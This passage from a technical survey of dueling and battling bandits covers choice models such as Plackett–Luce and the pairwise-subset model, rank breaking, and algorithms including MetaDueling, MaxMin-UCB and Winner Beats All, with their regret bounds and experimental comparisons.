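The estimate is slightly biased because the link is curved, but the bias shrinks with δ. The regret depends on what else the learner can assume about the losses. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate, and smoothness means that its gradient doesn't change abruptly. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

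| Losses | Order of regret | At a million rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Strongly convex | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Smooth and convex | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Smooth and strongly convex | √T | 1,000 |

Under strong convexity, noise in the gradient method's estimates adds regret of order 1/δ² instead of √T/δ. Smoothness reduces the error from dueling distant points from order δ to order δ². Either improvement alone gives regret of order T^(2/3) with the best δ. To use both, the algorithm explores an ellipsoid around the current point and shrinks it over time. For a utility that never changes, Kumagai had already reached regret of about √T in 2017 under similar conditions.

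### Zooming in with a shared reference option

If the utility has several peaks, a learner that follows the slope can end up on a minor one. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, assume only that the utility is Lipschitz, meaning that the utilities of two options differ by at most the distance between them.

With scores, a learner can exploit this by dividing the space into regions, discarding those with low averages and dividing the rest more finely. With duels, the averages are comparable only if every region faces the same opponent, so Sharma and colleagues use one reference option for all the regions. Their algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, works in stages:

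1. Start with the whole space as one cube. Draw random options from the cube, duel each against the reference, and record how far their win rate is above or below one half.
2. Discard the cube if this result is clearly below a benchmark from the previous stage. Otherwise, halve the cube along every axis and test each part in the same way, down to the smallest size allowed in this stage.
3. Draw a new reference from the smallest cube with the best result. Duel fresh options from that cube against the new reference to set the next benchmark.
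4. Start the next stage with the new reference, and allow cubes half as wide.

A cube of width r gets 16 log(T/δ)/r² duels, where δ is now the permitted error probability. With high probability, this keeps the sampling error below r. Differences among options within the cube add an error of at most Γr, where Γ is the steepest slope of the link. The benchmark has a similar error, so the learner discards a cube only if it falls short of the benchmark by more than 2r(1 + Γ). This margin makes the learner unlikely to discard the cube that contains the best option. After the last stage, the learner duels the final reference against itself.

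The regret is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where z is the zooming dimension. Covering all the options within ε of the best takes about ε^(−z) balls of radius ε, so a larger z means more small regions to explore. If the utility falls off steeply in every direction from a single peak, a fixed number of balls is enough however small ε is, so z = 0 and the regret is about √T. On a rounded peak in two dimensions, the near-best options cover a wider area, so z = 1 and the regret is about T^(2/3).

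Under a linear link, no dueling algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. As in the lower bound for linear scores, the proof simulates duels with an ordinary bandit, here one with rewards of 0 or 1. The learner plays both options, the higher reward wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If x and y have average rewards μ(x) and μ(y), x wins with probability

μ(x)(1 − μ(y)) + ½[μ(x)μ(y) + (1 − μ(x))(1 − μ(y))] = ½(1 + μ(x) − μ(y)).

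This is exactly the linear link, so each gap in winning probability is half the corresponding gap in average reward, and the two plays add exactly twice the regret of the duel. The known lower bound on the rate for ordinary Lipschitz bandits therefore also applies to dueling algorithms. ARC-DUELLI matches that bound up to logarithmic factors, so seeing only the winner worsens the rate here by at most those factors.

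ARC-DUELLI requires the zooming dimension and an upper bound on Γ as inputs. If this bound is too low, the learner may discard the best region. The link must also have a minimum slope over the whole range of utility differences, so the guarantee weakens when results are nearly certain.

In the main experiment, the options were points in a square and each run lasted 100 million rounds. The algorithm started from a reference far from the best option and moved close to that option in all 50 runs, with much lower regret than the Interleaved Filter applied to a uniform grid. The utility was concave with a single peak, so the experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm works when there are several peaks. It also doesn't compare the algorithm with a gradient method.

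## How one winner is drawn from a larger set

The preference matrix gives the winning probabilities for every duel, but it doesn't determine how often A would win if the learner showed it together with B, C and D.

There are too many sets for the learner to estimate the winning probabilities in each one separately. A hundred options form about 75 million sets of five and 17 trillion sets of ten, so even a very long run would miss nearly all of them. The learner therefore needs a choice model, a rule that derives the winning probabilities in every set from far fewer unknowns.

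### Averaged duels or shares of weight

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Battle of Bandits*, introduced the battling problem together with the pairwise-subset model, which averages entries of the preference matrix. Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, writes option i's probability of winning in a set S of k options as

W(i | S) = Σ 2P(i,j) / (k(k − 1)),

where the sum runs over the other options j in S. Drawing two options at random from the set, dueling them, and declaring the winner of that duel the winner of the whole set gives the same probabilities. Akash and colleagues use this in their proofs to simulate a larger set with a single duel.

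The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry instead. Each option wins with probability equal to its share of the set's total weight:

Pr(i | S) = w(i) / Σ w(j), where the sum runs over every option j in S, including i.

In the running example, A beats B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.67 and 0.75, which sum to 2.02. For a set of four, the pairwise-subset model multiplies this sum by 2/(4 × 3) = 1/6, so A wins with probability 0.34. Under Plackett–Luce, A has 6 of the total weight of 15, so it wins with probability 0.40.

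| Option | Pairwise-subset | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The two models give the same win probabilities for every duel, but in larger sets the pairwise-subset probabilities are closer together. An option can win only if it is in the randomly drawn pair, which happens with probability 2/k. In a set of ten, even an option that wins every duel wins the set only 20 percent of the time. Under Plackett–Luce, an option with a large enough weight nearly always wins.

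The pairwise-subset model works with any preference matrix, including one with cycles. But suppose the learner shows A and D, then adds a third option that loses every duel. D's chance of winning rises from 0.25 to (0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.42, because D is sometimes paired with the new option instead of A. This is odd because a user who simply picks a favourite would have no reason to switch from A to D.

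Random utility models describe users who pick a favourite from the whole set. Each option has a fixed value, each round adds random noise to every value, and the option with the highest total wins. Adding an option cannot raise another option's chance of winning, because an option with the highest total in the larger set also has the highest total in the smaller one. In the pairwise-subset model, adding an option can raise another's chance, so it is not a random utility model.

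Plackett–Luce is a random utility model in which each option's value is the logarithm of its weight, with independent Gumbel noise added. Normally distributed noise gives the multinomial probit model, which has no simple formula for the winning probabilities. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, note that almost all earlier work on finding the best option from sets assumed Plackett–Luce, probably because of a property that makes its results easy to use.

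### Turning one winner into pairwise results

Plackett–Luce satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between two options' chances of winning to be the same in every set that contains both. A and B win the full set with probabilities 6/15 and 4/15, so if one of them wins, it is A with probability 6/10. The total weight cancels, so this probability is still 0.60 if the learner removes C and D or adds fifty other options.

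The learner can use rank breaking, which turns each winner into pairwise wins over the losers shown with it. If A wins when shown with B, C and D, the learner records one win for A over each of them, but nothing about how they compare with each other. It then estimates P(A,B) from the rounds in which it showed both A and B and one of them won. The records fit in the same K × K table that RUCB uses, however large the sets are.

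Rank breaking doesn't work without modification under the pairwise-subset model. Given that A or B won the full set, the winner was A with probability 0.336/(0.336 + 0.273) = 0.55, not 0.60. Other sets would give other values, so an estimate that pools results across sets would depend on which sets the learner showed.

### Why the estimates are reliable

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that estimates from rank breaking are as reliable as estimates from real duels. Suppose every set the learner shows contains both i and j. Let n(i) be the number of rounds that i wins, and n(i,j) the number that either of them wins. For any error η between 0 and 1 and any positive whole number v,

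Pr[n(i)/n(i,j) ≥ P(i,j) + η and n(i,j) ≥ v] ≤ exp(−2vη²).

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, and it matches Hoeffding's inequality for v duels. For example, with v = 200, the probability that A and B together win at least 200 rounds and the estimate of A's chance is still too high by 0.10 or more is at most 1.8 percent.

This result isn't obvious, because the learner chooses each set after seeing earlier winners, and the number of useful rounds is random. The proof handles both problems with a coupling argument, which replaces the real process with another that produces winners with exactly the same probabilities. For A and B, the replacement works as follows:

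1. Before the run starts, prepare a long list of independent results, each naming A with probability 0.60 and B otherwise.
2. In each round, toss a separate coin to decide whether the winner is one of these two options. For the full set, the probability is 10/15.
3. If it is neither, draw the winner from the other options in proportion to their weights.
4. If it is one of them, take the next unused result on the list.

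A then wins the full set with probability 10/15 × 0.60 = 0.40, as Plackett–Luce requires. Independence of irrelevant alternatives ensures that the same list works for every other set. The learner's choices can affect how fast it uses up the list, but not the results still to come. A's win rate over B is therefore an average of independent results, and the usual bounds for such averages apply.

Records for different pairs are related, since a single win for A counts against B, C and D at once. The learner can still limit the chance of any error by adding up the error probabilities of all pairs, because this limit holds whether or not the errors are independent.

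### When other options change the comparison

Near-duplicates can make rank breaking favour the wrong option. Suppose A′ is almost identical to A, and 60 percent of users prefer both to B. If the learner shows A, A′ and B, those users split evenly between A and A′, so each wins 30 percent of the time and B wins 40 percent. Rank breaking then estimates A's win rate against B as 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. The learner ranks B above A, although A wins 60 percent of their duels, and showing the same set more often narrows the confidence interval around this wrong estimate.

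Plackett–Luce would predict winning probabilities of 0.375 for A, 0.375 for A′ and 0.25 for B. It treats the copy as a new competitor that takes users from A and B in proportion to their weights, but the copy takes them only from A. In random-utility terms, Plackett–Luce assumes that the noise for A and A′ is independent, when it is nearly the same in each round.

If the noise is independent but not Gumbel, the error is smaller. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, A has a value of 0.2, and every other option, including B, has a value of 0. A beats B in 68 percent of duels. In a set of ten, A wins 30 percent of the time and B wins 7.8 percent, so A wins 79 percent of the rounds that either A or B wins. Rank breaking therefore overestimates A's chance of beating B in a duel, but still ranks A above B correctly.

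Saha and Gopalan's 2020 paper compares two options, i and j, using the advantage ratio, which is i's chance of winning a set divided by j's. If the ratio stays above 1 in every set of size k that contains both options, winner counts still show that i is better. Under Plackett–Luce, the ratio is always e^Δ, where Δ is i's value minus j's. For standard normal noise, it is at least 1 + 4Δ/3 when Δ is small. Saha and Gopalan derive similar lower bounds for several other noise distributions, and none depends on k.

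How a system displays its options can also affect the comparison. In *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation*, Brost, Seldin and colleagues (2016) compare several rankers at once by merging their lists. Users rarely look beyond the first ten results, so a merged list of more than ten rankers may leave out some rankers' top suggestions. This distorts the pairwise probabilities, and it can happen with fewer rankers too. They point out that their algorithm can tolerate distortion among inferior rankers, as long as the best ranker's chance of beating each of the others stays clearly above one half.

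### The generalized Condorcet winner

*Choice Bandits* (Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal, 2020) uses a similar idea to avoid committing to one choice model. It defines a generalized Condorcet winner as an option that wins more often than any other option in every set containing it. That option doesn't have to win most of the time; in a set of ten, 11 percent is enough if every other option wins less often.

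Every random utility model with independent, identically distributed noise has a generalized Condorcet winner if a single option has the highest value. The example with A and A′ has no such winner, because A beats B in a duel but B wins most often when the learner shows A, A′ and B together.

A generalized Condorcet winner is always a Condorcet winner, since pairs are also sets, but a Condorcet winner isn't always a generalized one. In an earlier example, X beat Y and Z with probability 0.51 each, and Y beat Z with probability 0.90. Under the pairwise-subset model, X wins the set of three with probability 0.34, Y with 0.46 and Z with 0.20. The option that wins most often under this model is the set's Borda winner, which has the highest average chance of beating the others in the set.

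Rank breaking works for comparisons with the generalized Condorcet winner even without independence of irrelevant alternatives. Consider the rounds won by the best option or some rival i, and let p be the lowest probability, over all sets containing both, that such a win goes to the best option. The supplement to *Choice Bandits* proves that the probability that there are at least v such rounds and the best option is not ahead of i is at most exp(−v × d(1/2, p)), where d is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example with uniform noise, p is 0.68 for A against B, so the bound is about 0.1 percent when v = 100.

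The proof adapts the coupling argument. Each result in the list is now a win for the best option with probability p, its chance of beating i in the set where it does worst against i. In any other set, the best option should win more of these rounds, so the process changes some of i's wins into wins for the best option. With ten options and uniform noise, it changes about 36 percent of B's wins. The best option's record is therefore never worse than in the list. The proof doesn't guarantee this for two inferior options, whose order may depend on the set.

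### Rules that differ between papers

The names "battling", "multi-dueling" and "choice" bandits don't reliably indicate what feedback the learner receives. Brost and colleagues use "multi-dueling" for a problem in which the learner sees the outcome of every pair in the set, while Gajane uses it for winner feedback, as do Akash and colleagues. Sui and colleagues allow either kind of feedback, or outcomes from only some of the pairs. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) includes one version of the problem with top-m feedback and another with full rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, the environment produces a full ranking by drawing a winner, removing it, drawing the next place from the rest, and so on.

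| Work | Set shown | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Brost and colleagues | any number of distinct options | all pairs |
| Sui and colleagues | k options, repeats allowed | all pairs, some pairs or the winner |
| *Battle of Bandits* | exactly k, repeats allowed | winner |
| Gajane; Akash and colleagues | exactly k, repeats allowed | winner |
| *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* | exactly k distinct options | winner or top m |
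| *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, first version | up to k distinct options | winner or top m |
| *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, second version | exactly k distinct options | full ranking |
| *Choice Bandits* | up to k distinct options | winner |

Whether the learner can stop adding regret depends on which sets it may show. If the learner can show fewer than k options, it can eventually show only A. If it can repeat options, it can fill the set with copies of A. But if it must show exactly three distinct options, even the best set, A, B and C, has an average gap of 0.089, so regret measured against A grows in proportion to T. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* avoids this problem because its goal is identification. The second version in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* instead compares the set shown with the k options of highest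 weight.

Repeats also let the learner measure pairwise probabilities under the pairwise-subset model. Both Akash et al. and Gajane fill the set with copies of just two options, in equal numbers if k is even. With two copies each of A and B, the randomly drawn pair is mixed with probability 2/3, both A with probability 1/6, and both B with probability 1/6. If A beats B with probability 0.60, a copy of A wins with probability 1/6 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.567. The learner can recover 0.60 by subtracting 1/6 and dividing by 2/3. Without this correction, the options stay in the same order, but every gap shrinks by the same factor, which approaches one half as k grows.

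Regret for sets also has several versions. Brost and colleagues and Akash and colleagues average the best option's gaps over the options in the set, as in the dueling problem. Gajane instead averages the shortfalls in Borda score. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* averages the shortfalls in Plackett–Luce weight, with the best weight set to 1. *Choice Bandits* adds the best option to the set if it isn't already there, then sums the differences between its winning probability and those of the options shown. Under Plackett–Luce, the running example gives:

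| Version of regret | A, B, C and D | B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.129 | 0.172 |
| Average shortfall in weight | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Sum of differences in winning probability | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Including A in the set lowers both averages but leaves the sum unchanged. The average shortfall in weight is between two and four times the average gap, so a bound on one also bounds the other up to a constant factor.

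The sum is also within constant factors of the averages under Plackett–Luce if the weights have fixed upper and lower limits, but this may not hold in other models. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the best option has a 0.51 probability of winning in any set, and the others share the rest equally. The regret is then 0.02 for a set of two and 4.1 for a set of ten.

### Choosing products to sell

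Dynamic assortment optimisation resembles the battling problem but has a different goal. A shop offers up to k products with known prices, and each customer buys one or nothing. The shop tries to maximise its expected revenue.

The most popular product may not belong in the assortment that earns the most. Suppose A sells for $2 and D for $10, with the same weights as before (6 for A and 2 for D), and buying nothing has a weight of 5. Offering D alone earns an average of 10 × 2/7 = $2.86 per customer. Adding A reduces this to (2 × 6 + 10 × 2)/13 = $2.46, because some customers who would have bought D choose the cheaper product.

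The option of buying nothing also gives the shop information that a battling learner doesn't get. Multiplying every product's weight by ten would leave the winner probabilities in the battling problem unchanged, but in the shop it would reduce the share of customers who buy nothing. The shop can therefore learn about a product by offering it alone, whereas a battling learner learns nothing from a set of one, because the same option always wins. The shop also sees the revenue from each customer, while the battling learner never observes its regret.

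## Algorithms that choose which set to show

There are too many possible sets to keep a record for each, so the main algorithms choose sets using records of single options or pairs. Some fill the set with copies of two options, which turns the round into a duel. Others use pairwise win rates to build a set of distinct options.

### The Battling algorithms

In *Battle of Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan propose three algorithms for the pairwise-subset model, in which two randomly drawn members of the set duel and the winner wins the set. Battling-Doubler and Battling-MultiSBM extend Doubler and MultiSBM, Ailon and colleagues' reductions, which use ordinary bandit algorithms to choose options for duels. Like the originals, they assume winning probabilities are linear in hidden utilities.

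The linear link makes this extension possible. Averaging it over the other k − 1 places in the set gives option i a winning probability of

(1 + u(i) − ū)/k,

where u(i) is the option's utility and ū is the average utility of the other places. If the strategy for the other places stays fixed, choosing the remaining option is an ordinary bandit problem, just as it is in a duel. However, the differences in reward shrink as the set grows. With utilities of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, A's lead is 0.10 in a duel but only 0.02 in a set of ten.

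Battling-Duel works for any pairwise-subset model with a Condorcet winner, even without a linear link. It uses a dueling algorithm to propose two options, then fills the set with copies of them. Its regret is of order (K/Δ) log T, where Δ is the winner's smallest gap. Saha and Gopalan also prove a lower bound of order K log T, so the dependence on K and T is the best possible.

### MetaDueling

MetaDueling, which Akash and colleagues introduced in March 2026, extends this idea to any dueling algorithm that accepts a win or a loss as feedback. It stores nothing beyond what that algorithm stores. Each round has three steps:

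1. The dueling algorithm proposes two options, x and y.
2. The learner fills half the set with copies of x and half with copies of y. If k is odd, a coin toss decides which option gets the extra copy.
3. If a copy of x wins the set, the learner reports a win for x to the dueling algorithm. Otherwise, it reports a win for y.

The copies weaken the signal because two copies of the same option may duel each other. For even k, suppose the model draws two places at random. Whichever option is in the first place, k/2 of the remaining k − 1 places contain the other one. The probability that x faces y is therefore

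β = (k/2)/(k − 1) = k/(2(k − 1)).

In that case, x wins with probability P(x,y). Otherwise, both places contain the same option, which is x half the time. The total probability that a copy of x wins is

(1 − β)/2 + β × P(x,y).

Subtracting 1/2 leaves β × (P(x,y) − 1/2), so every gap is multiplied by β. β is 1 for a duel, 2/3 for a set of four and 5/9 for a set of ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the set grows. For odd k, β is (k + 1)/(2k).

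The coin toss matters when k is odd. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its duels with B. A wins 40 percent of the time in a set with one copy of A and two of B, and 73 percent of the time in a set with two copies of A and one of B. Averaged over the two outcomes of the toss, A wins 57 percent of the time, which correctly puts it ahead of B.

Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the results follow a valid preference matrix with the same Condorcet winner. The dueling algorithm's guarantee applies to that matrix, and dividing the regret by β expresses it in terms of the original gaps. For example, Versatile-DB's bound for any sequence of preferences with a consistent winner was 801 for four options and 10,000 rounds. With sets of ten, it rises to about 1,442.

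When preferences are fixed, smaller gaps also make the dueling algorithm take longer to rule out inferior options. The main term of the logarithmic bound therefore grows by a factor of 1/β², which is 3.24 for sets of ten and always less than 4. The order of each bound stays the same and is the best possible.

Akash and colleagues say that MetaDueling can also use contextual dueling algorithms, but those that assume a particular link function may need adjusting. In a set of ten, copies of an option that wins every duel win only 7/9 of the time. An algorithm that fits an ordinary logistic curve would treat this as a moderate lead, so it would need a rescaled curve.

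### Borda targets when preferences change

MetaDueling with Versatile-DB requires the same Condorcet winner in every round. Gajane removes this requirement by comparing the learner with the option that has the highest total Borda score over the whole run. Gajane's algorithm, MiDEX, uses the estimated totals and exponential weights of Dueling-EXP3, but it draws two options and fills the set with copies of them.

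MiDEX adjusts the result to account for the copies before updating the total for x, the first option drawn. On average, the adjusted result equals x's chance of winning a duel. In a set of four, a win for x counts as 1.25 and a loss as −0.25.

The expected regret is at most 8.13(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for any set size. With four options and a million rounds, this bound is about 144,000, compared with 106,000 for Dueling-EXP3. The corrected values vary more than ordinary wins and losses, so the constant in Gajane's more detailed bound rises from about 6.7 for pairs to about 8 for very large sets. Gajane also proves a lower bound of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the upper bound up to constant and logarithmic factors.

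### Starting with fixed preferences and watching for change

MiDEX has the same T^(2/3) bound even if preferences never change. SA-MiDEX, the second algorithm from Akash and colleagues, starts by assuming that they are fixed and abandons this assumption if the results contradict it. It stores pairwise results and uses sets of copies throughout:

1. The learner first compares every pair equally often to establish baseline win rates.
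2. It then takes the remaining options in turn, compares each with a random opponent, and eliminates any option whose Borda score is clearly below another's. Once one option remains, the learner fills the set with it.
3. In a small and shrinking share of rounds, about K log t / t, the learner compares a random pair to check for changes.
4. For each pair, it compares the number of wins since the baseline with the number the baseline predicts. If the difference exceeds τ(√n + 1), where n is the number of new comparisons, the learner switches permanently to MiDEX's exponential weights.

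For four options and a million rounds, τ is about 21.5. After 10,000 new comparisons of one pair, the average win rate must differ from the baseline by about 0.22 to trigger a switch. Smaller changes can go undetected for a long time, but the analysis shows that the regret they add is at most of order K√(T log(KT)).

With fixed preferences, the regret bound is of order

K² log(KT) + K log² T + Σ K log(KT)/gap²,

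where each gap is an option's shortfall in Borda score. The three terms come from the baseline, the random checks and the elimination phase. With changing preferences, the bound is of order K√(T log(KT)) + K^(1/3) T^(2/3) (log K)^(1/3). In the published version, Akash and colleagues note that this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when T is greater than K⁴.

The guarantee for fixed preferences is much weaker. With 100 options and a planned run of a million rounds, the baseline alone would take about 2.6 million rounds. In the running example, the learner would also typically need about 900,000 comparisons involving B before it could eliminate B, so B would still remain after a million rounds.

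Part of this delay comes from SA-MiDEX's confidence intervals, which allow for the largest error against any single opponent even though errors against different opponents partly cancel in the average. As a result, the elimination term can be K times larger than the K/Δ² order that Saha and colleagues found to be optimal for duels, ignoring logarithms.

The March version also has a gap in its proof that fixed preferences almost never trigger a switch. The baseline is an estimate, and its error adds an amount proportional to n to the difference in step 4, while the threshold grows only like √n. If two options meet often enough, this error alone can trigger the switch, and the learner then can't return to the method designed for fixed preferences.

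### The objection to copies

All of these copy-based algorithms need a system that can show the same option more than once. A shop with ten places on a page is unlikely to show two products five times each. Akash and colleagues also acknowledge that using only two distinct options may waste the chance to compare more at once.

The proofs also depend on the pairwise-subset model, because other choice models treat copies differently. Under Plackett–Luce, five copies of A and five of B have combined weights of 30 and 20, so A wins 60 percent of the time, as in a duel. The gaps then don't shrink, which helps the learner. But when k is odd, the distortion under Plackett–Luce varies from pair to pair, so converting by a single factor β no longer works.

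### MaxMin-UCB

In *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, Saha and Gopalan avoid copies by building sets of distinct options. Their algorithm, MaxMin-UCB, assumes the Plackett–Luce model and works with top-m feedback. It uses rank breaking to fill the same K × K table of wins as RUCB, then calculates the same optimistic values. Each round works as follows:

1. List the candidates, which are the options with optimistic values above one half against every other option.
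2. If there is only one candidate, show it alone and make it the favourite.
3. Otherwise, start the set with the favourite if it is still a candidate, or with any candidate if it is not.
4. Add m options to the set, one at a time. Each time, find every remaining option's lowest optimistic value against the current members, and add the option for which this value is highest.

The algorithm is named for its last step, which maximises a minimum. This step favours options that might still beat every member of the set, because a clear loss to even one member lowers an option's value.

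Take the running example after the 600 duels used to illustrate RUCB, and suppose the learner now receives top-2 feedback, so it shows three options. A and B are the only candidates. If the set starts with A, the optimistic values of the others are:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A | 0.504 | 0.498 | 0.491 |
| Against B | | 0.656 | 0.634 |

B has the highest value against A, so it joins first. C's lowest value against A and B is 0.498, and D's is 0.491, so C joins next. The learner shows A, B and C. If A comes first and B second, the learner records that A beat B and C, and that B beat C.

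Before comparing these minimum values, the full method checks which of the remaining options could still beat all the others outside the set. If too few pass to fill the set, it adds all of them and repeats the check on the rest. In this example, B, C and D all pass, so the check changes nothing.

Once B's optimistic value against A falls below one half, the learner shows A alone until B becomes a candidate again, as in RUCB.

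MaxMin-UCB always shows either m + 1 options or a single one. With winner feedback, m is 1, so it shows only pairs or single options, even if the rules allow sets of fifty.

The regret, measured by the average shortfall in Plackett–Luce weight, is of order (K/m) log T. The proof uses the smallest gap for every option, which makes the bound loose when some options are much worse than others. In the running example with winner feedback and α = 0.51, the coefficient of log T is about 153. Using each option's own gap in the same formula would reduce it to 63. At this α, the bound also includes the same impractically long initial period as RUCB's.

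Saha and Gopalan adapt the method for cases in which the learner must show exactly k distinct options and sees their full ranking. This version, Rec-MaxMin-UCB, tries to identify the best option, then the second best, and so on until it has k. It usually shows those k options, but replaces the weakest when another option might belong among them. Its regret, measured against the best k options, is of order ((K − k)/k) log T, ignoring factors that depend on the gaps.

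### Winner Beats All

Agarwal and colleagues designed the Winner Beats All algorithm for winner feedback and sets of up to k distinct options. It assumes that a generalized Condorcet winner exists, an option that wins most often in every set containing it. This assumption is much weaker than Plackett–Luce.

Without the Plackett–Luce assumption, the order of two inferior options may depend on which others are in the set, so Winner Beats All chooses one option in each set as the anchor and records only how the others do against it. For each option i and anchor j, it stores how often either of them won and how many of those times i won. This requires about K² pairs of counts, however large the sets are.

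The learner works in passes through a list of active options, which are those it has not yet ruled out:

1. At the start of a pass, choose as the anchor the option that is ahead of, or level with, the most others.
2. Show the anchor with up to k − 1 active options that are not ahead of it and have not had their turn in this pass. If there are places left, fill them with other active options.
3. Update the records. If every option still waiting is ahead of the anchor, replace the anchor with the option that is ahead of, or level with, the most of them.
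4. Once every active option has had its turn, recalculate the list and start another pass. The learner also does this early if it can't find an option to test against the anchor.

The test for ruling out an option i measures the evidence from its losing records in the same way as RMED, but can add it up over any group of opponents. The learner makes i inactive if it can find a group S whose total evidence is at least

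|S| log(KC) + log t,

where |S| is the number of opponents in the group and C is a setting. The first term requires more evidence from larger groups, to allow for the many groups the learner could choose from. The search is easy because the best group simply includes every opponent whose evidence exceeds log(KC).

Suppose the records from the 600 duels all come from rounds in which the stronger option was the anchor, and C = 1. The evidence required is log t, which is 6.4, plus log 4, or about 1.4, for each opponent in the group. The evidence against D is 7.3 from A and 2.0 from B. A's evidence alone is not enough, since 7.3 − 1.4 = 5.9 is below 6.4, but together they give 9.3 − 2.8 = 6.5, which is just enough to make D inactive. B and C reach only 4.6 and 5.4, so they stay active. If k = 3, the learner next shows A as the anchor with B and C.

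An inactive option can become active again as log t grows. If the best option is the only active one, it is also the anchor, and the learner shows it alone.

The coupling argument for the generalized Condorcet winner implies that the best option's record against each rival is reliable, so the best option is missing from the active list in only a limited number of passes. It eventually leads every rival and becomes the anchor. Evidence then accumulates against each rival, which becomes inactive once that evidence reaches about log t. Records between two inferior options may be misleading, but they can only delay this process.

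For any choice model with a generalized Condorcet winner, the regret bound is of order

K² log K/Δmin² + K × (Δmax/Δmin²) × log(TC).

Here Δ is the difference between the best option's and a rival's winning probabilities in the same set, divided by their sum. Δmin and Δmax are its smallest and largest values over all rivals and allowed sets. Under Plackett–Luce, the second term becomes Σ log(TC)/Δ(i), so each option's contribution depends on its own gap, unlike in the bound for MaxMin-UCB. The bound is on regret summed over the set, so its size isn't directly comparable with bounds on average regret.

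The theorem requires C to be at least 1/Δmin⁴, but the learner doesn't know Δmin. Agarwal and colleagues suggest C = T⁴, which is large enough unless the gaps are too small for any useful guarantee. This turns log(TC) into 5 log T. They also prove a lower bound of order K log T, so the theorem's upper bound still has the best possible dependence on K and T for long runs.

### Experiments on sets

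Saha and Gopalan compared MaxMin-UCB with Self-Sparring and with Battling-Duel, which used RUCB to propose pairs. They simulated Plackett–Luce preferences, allowed sets of ten and gave top-5 feedback, averaging the results over 50 runs. MaxMin-UCB had the lowest regret in every case. But the other two algorithms repeat options, so they can't make full use of a ranking, and Battling-Duel was designed for the pairwise-subset model. The results are therefore weak evidence about which algorithm would do best with winner feedback.

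Agarwal and colleagues did use winner feedback. They compared Winner Beats All with MaxMin-UCB on eight datasets, with sets of up to two and up to five options and ten runs of each experiment:

| Preferences | Datasets | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Plackett–Luce | 2 | 100 |
| Other simulated models with a generalized Condorcet winner | 3 | 100 |
| Sushi preferences | 1 | 16 |
| Irish election votes | 2 | 8 and 12 |

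Winner Beats All had lower regret than MaxMin-UCB on every dataset at both set sizes, including the two datasets that follow MaxMin-UCB's own model. The comparison with sets of two is fairer than the one with a limit of five, because MaxMin-UCB's published rule shows only pairs under winner feedback and so benefits little from the larger limit.

For duels, Winner Beats All did at least as well as RMED1, RUCB and Beat-the-Mean on all eight datasets, and was competitive with Double Thompson Sampling on most of them. All these experiments used C = 1, which is below the value the theorem requires. The results support the algorithm's design, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply at that setting.

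Agarwal and colleagues also tested the Battling algorithms and Self-Sparring, whose selections can repeat an option, by converting those selections into sets of distinct options. Winner Beats All easily outperformed them, but the paper omits these results because the conversion may discard information that the other algorithms had learned. Akash and colleagues report no experiments for MetaDueling or SA-MiDEX, so they support both algorithms only with proofs.

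## Whether larger sets speed up learning

With winner feedback, MaxMin-UCB loses little by never showing more than two options. Under the Plackett–Luce model, finding an option whose gap to the best is at most ε takes on the order of (K/ε²) log(1/δ) rounds in the worst case, and regret grows as K log T. Neither rate depends on the set size. Saha and Gopalan call the result for finding a near-best option surprising, since a set of fifty tests 25 times as many options at once as a duel. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for learning the complete order of the options.

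### How much one winner reveals

A larger set tests more options at once, but each option wins less often, and the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose an option wins the set with probability p. If its log-weight rises by a small amount x while the other weights stay the same, p rises by about p(1 − p)x. The result of one round, counted as 1 if the option wins and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). Dividing the squared change by the variance gives p(1 − p)x², so observing one winner gives Fisher information of p(1 − p) about the log-weight. The number of rounds needed to measure the log-weight to a given precision is inversely proportional to p(1 − p).

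With k equally good options, p is 1/k, and the information summed over the whole set is

k × (1/k)(1 − 1/k) = 1 − 1/k.

| Options shown | Information about each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The total information from one round is 0.5 units for a duel and always stays below 1, so even a very large set gives less than twice as much as a duel. For example, five duels can show each of ten options once, which gives 0.25 units about each option. Five rounds with all ten options give 0.45 units about each, or 1.8 times as much.

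A rougher explanation from Saha and Gopalan is that naming one winner out of k options conveys at most about log k bits. That limit is 1 bit for a duel and 6.6 bits for a set of a hundred, so on its own it would allow learning more than six times as fast. But when the options are nearly equal, most of those bits reflect only chance.

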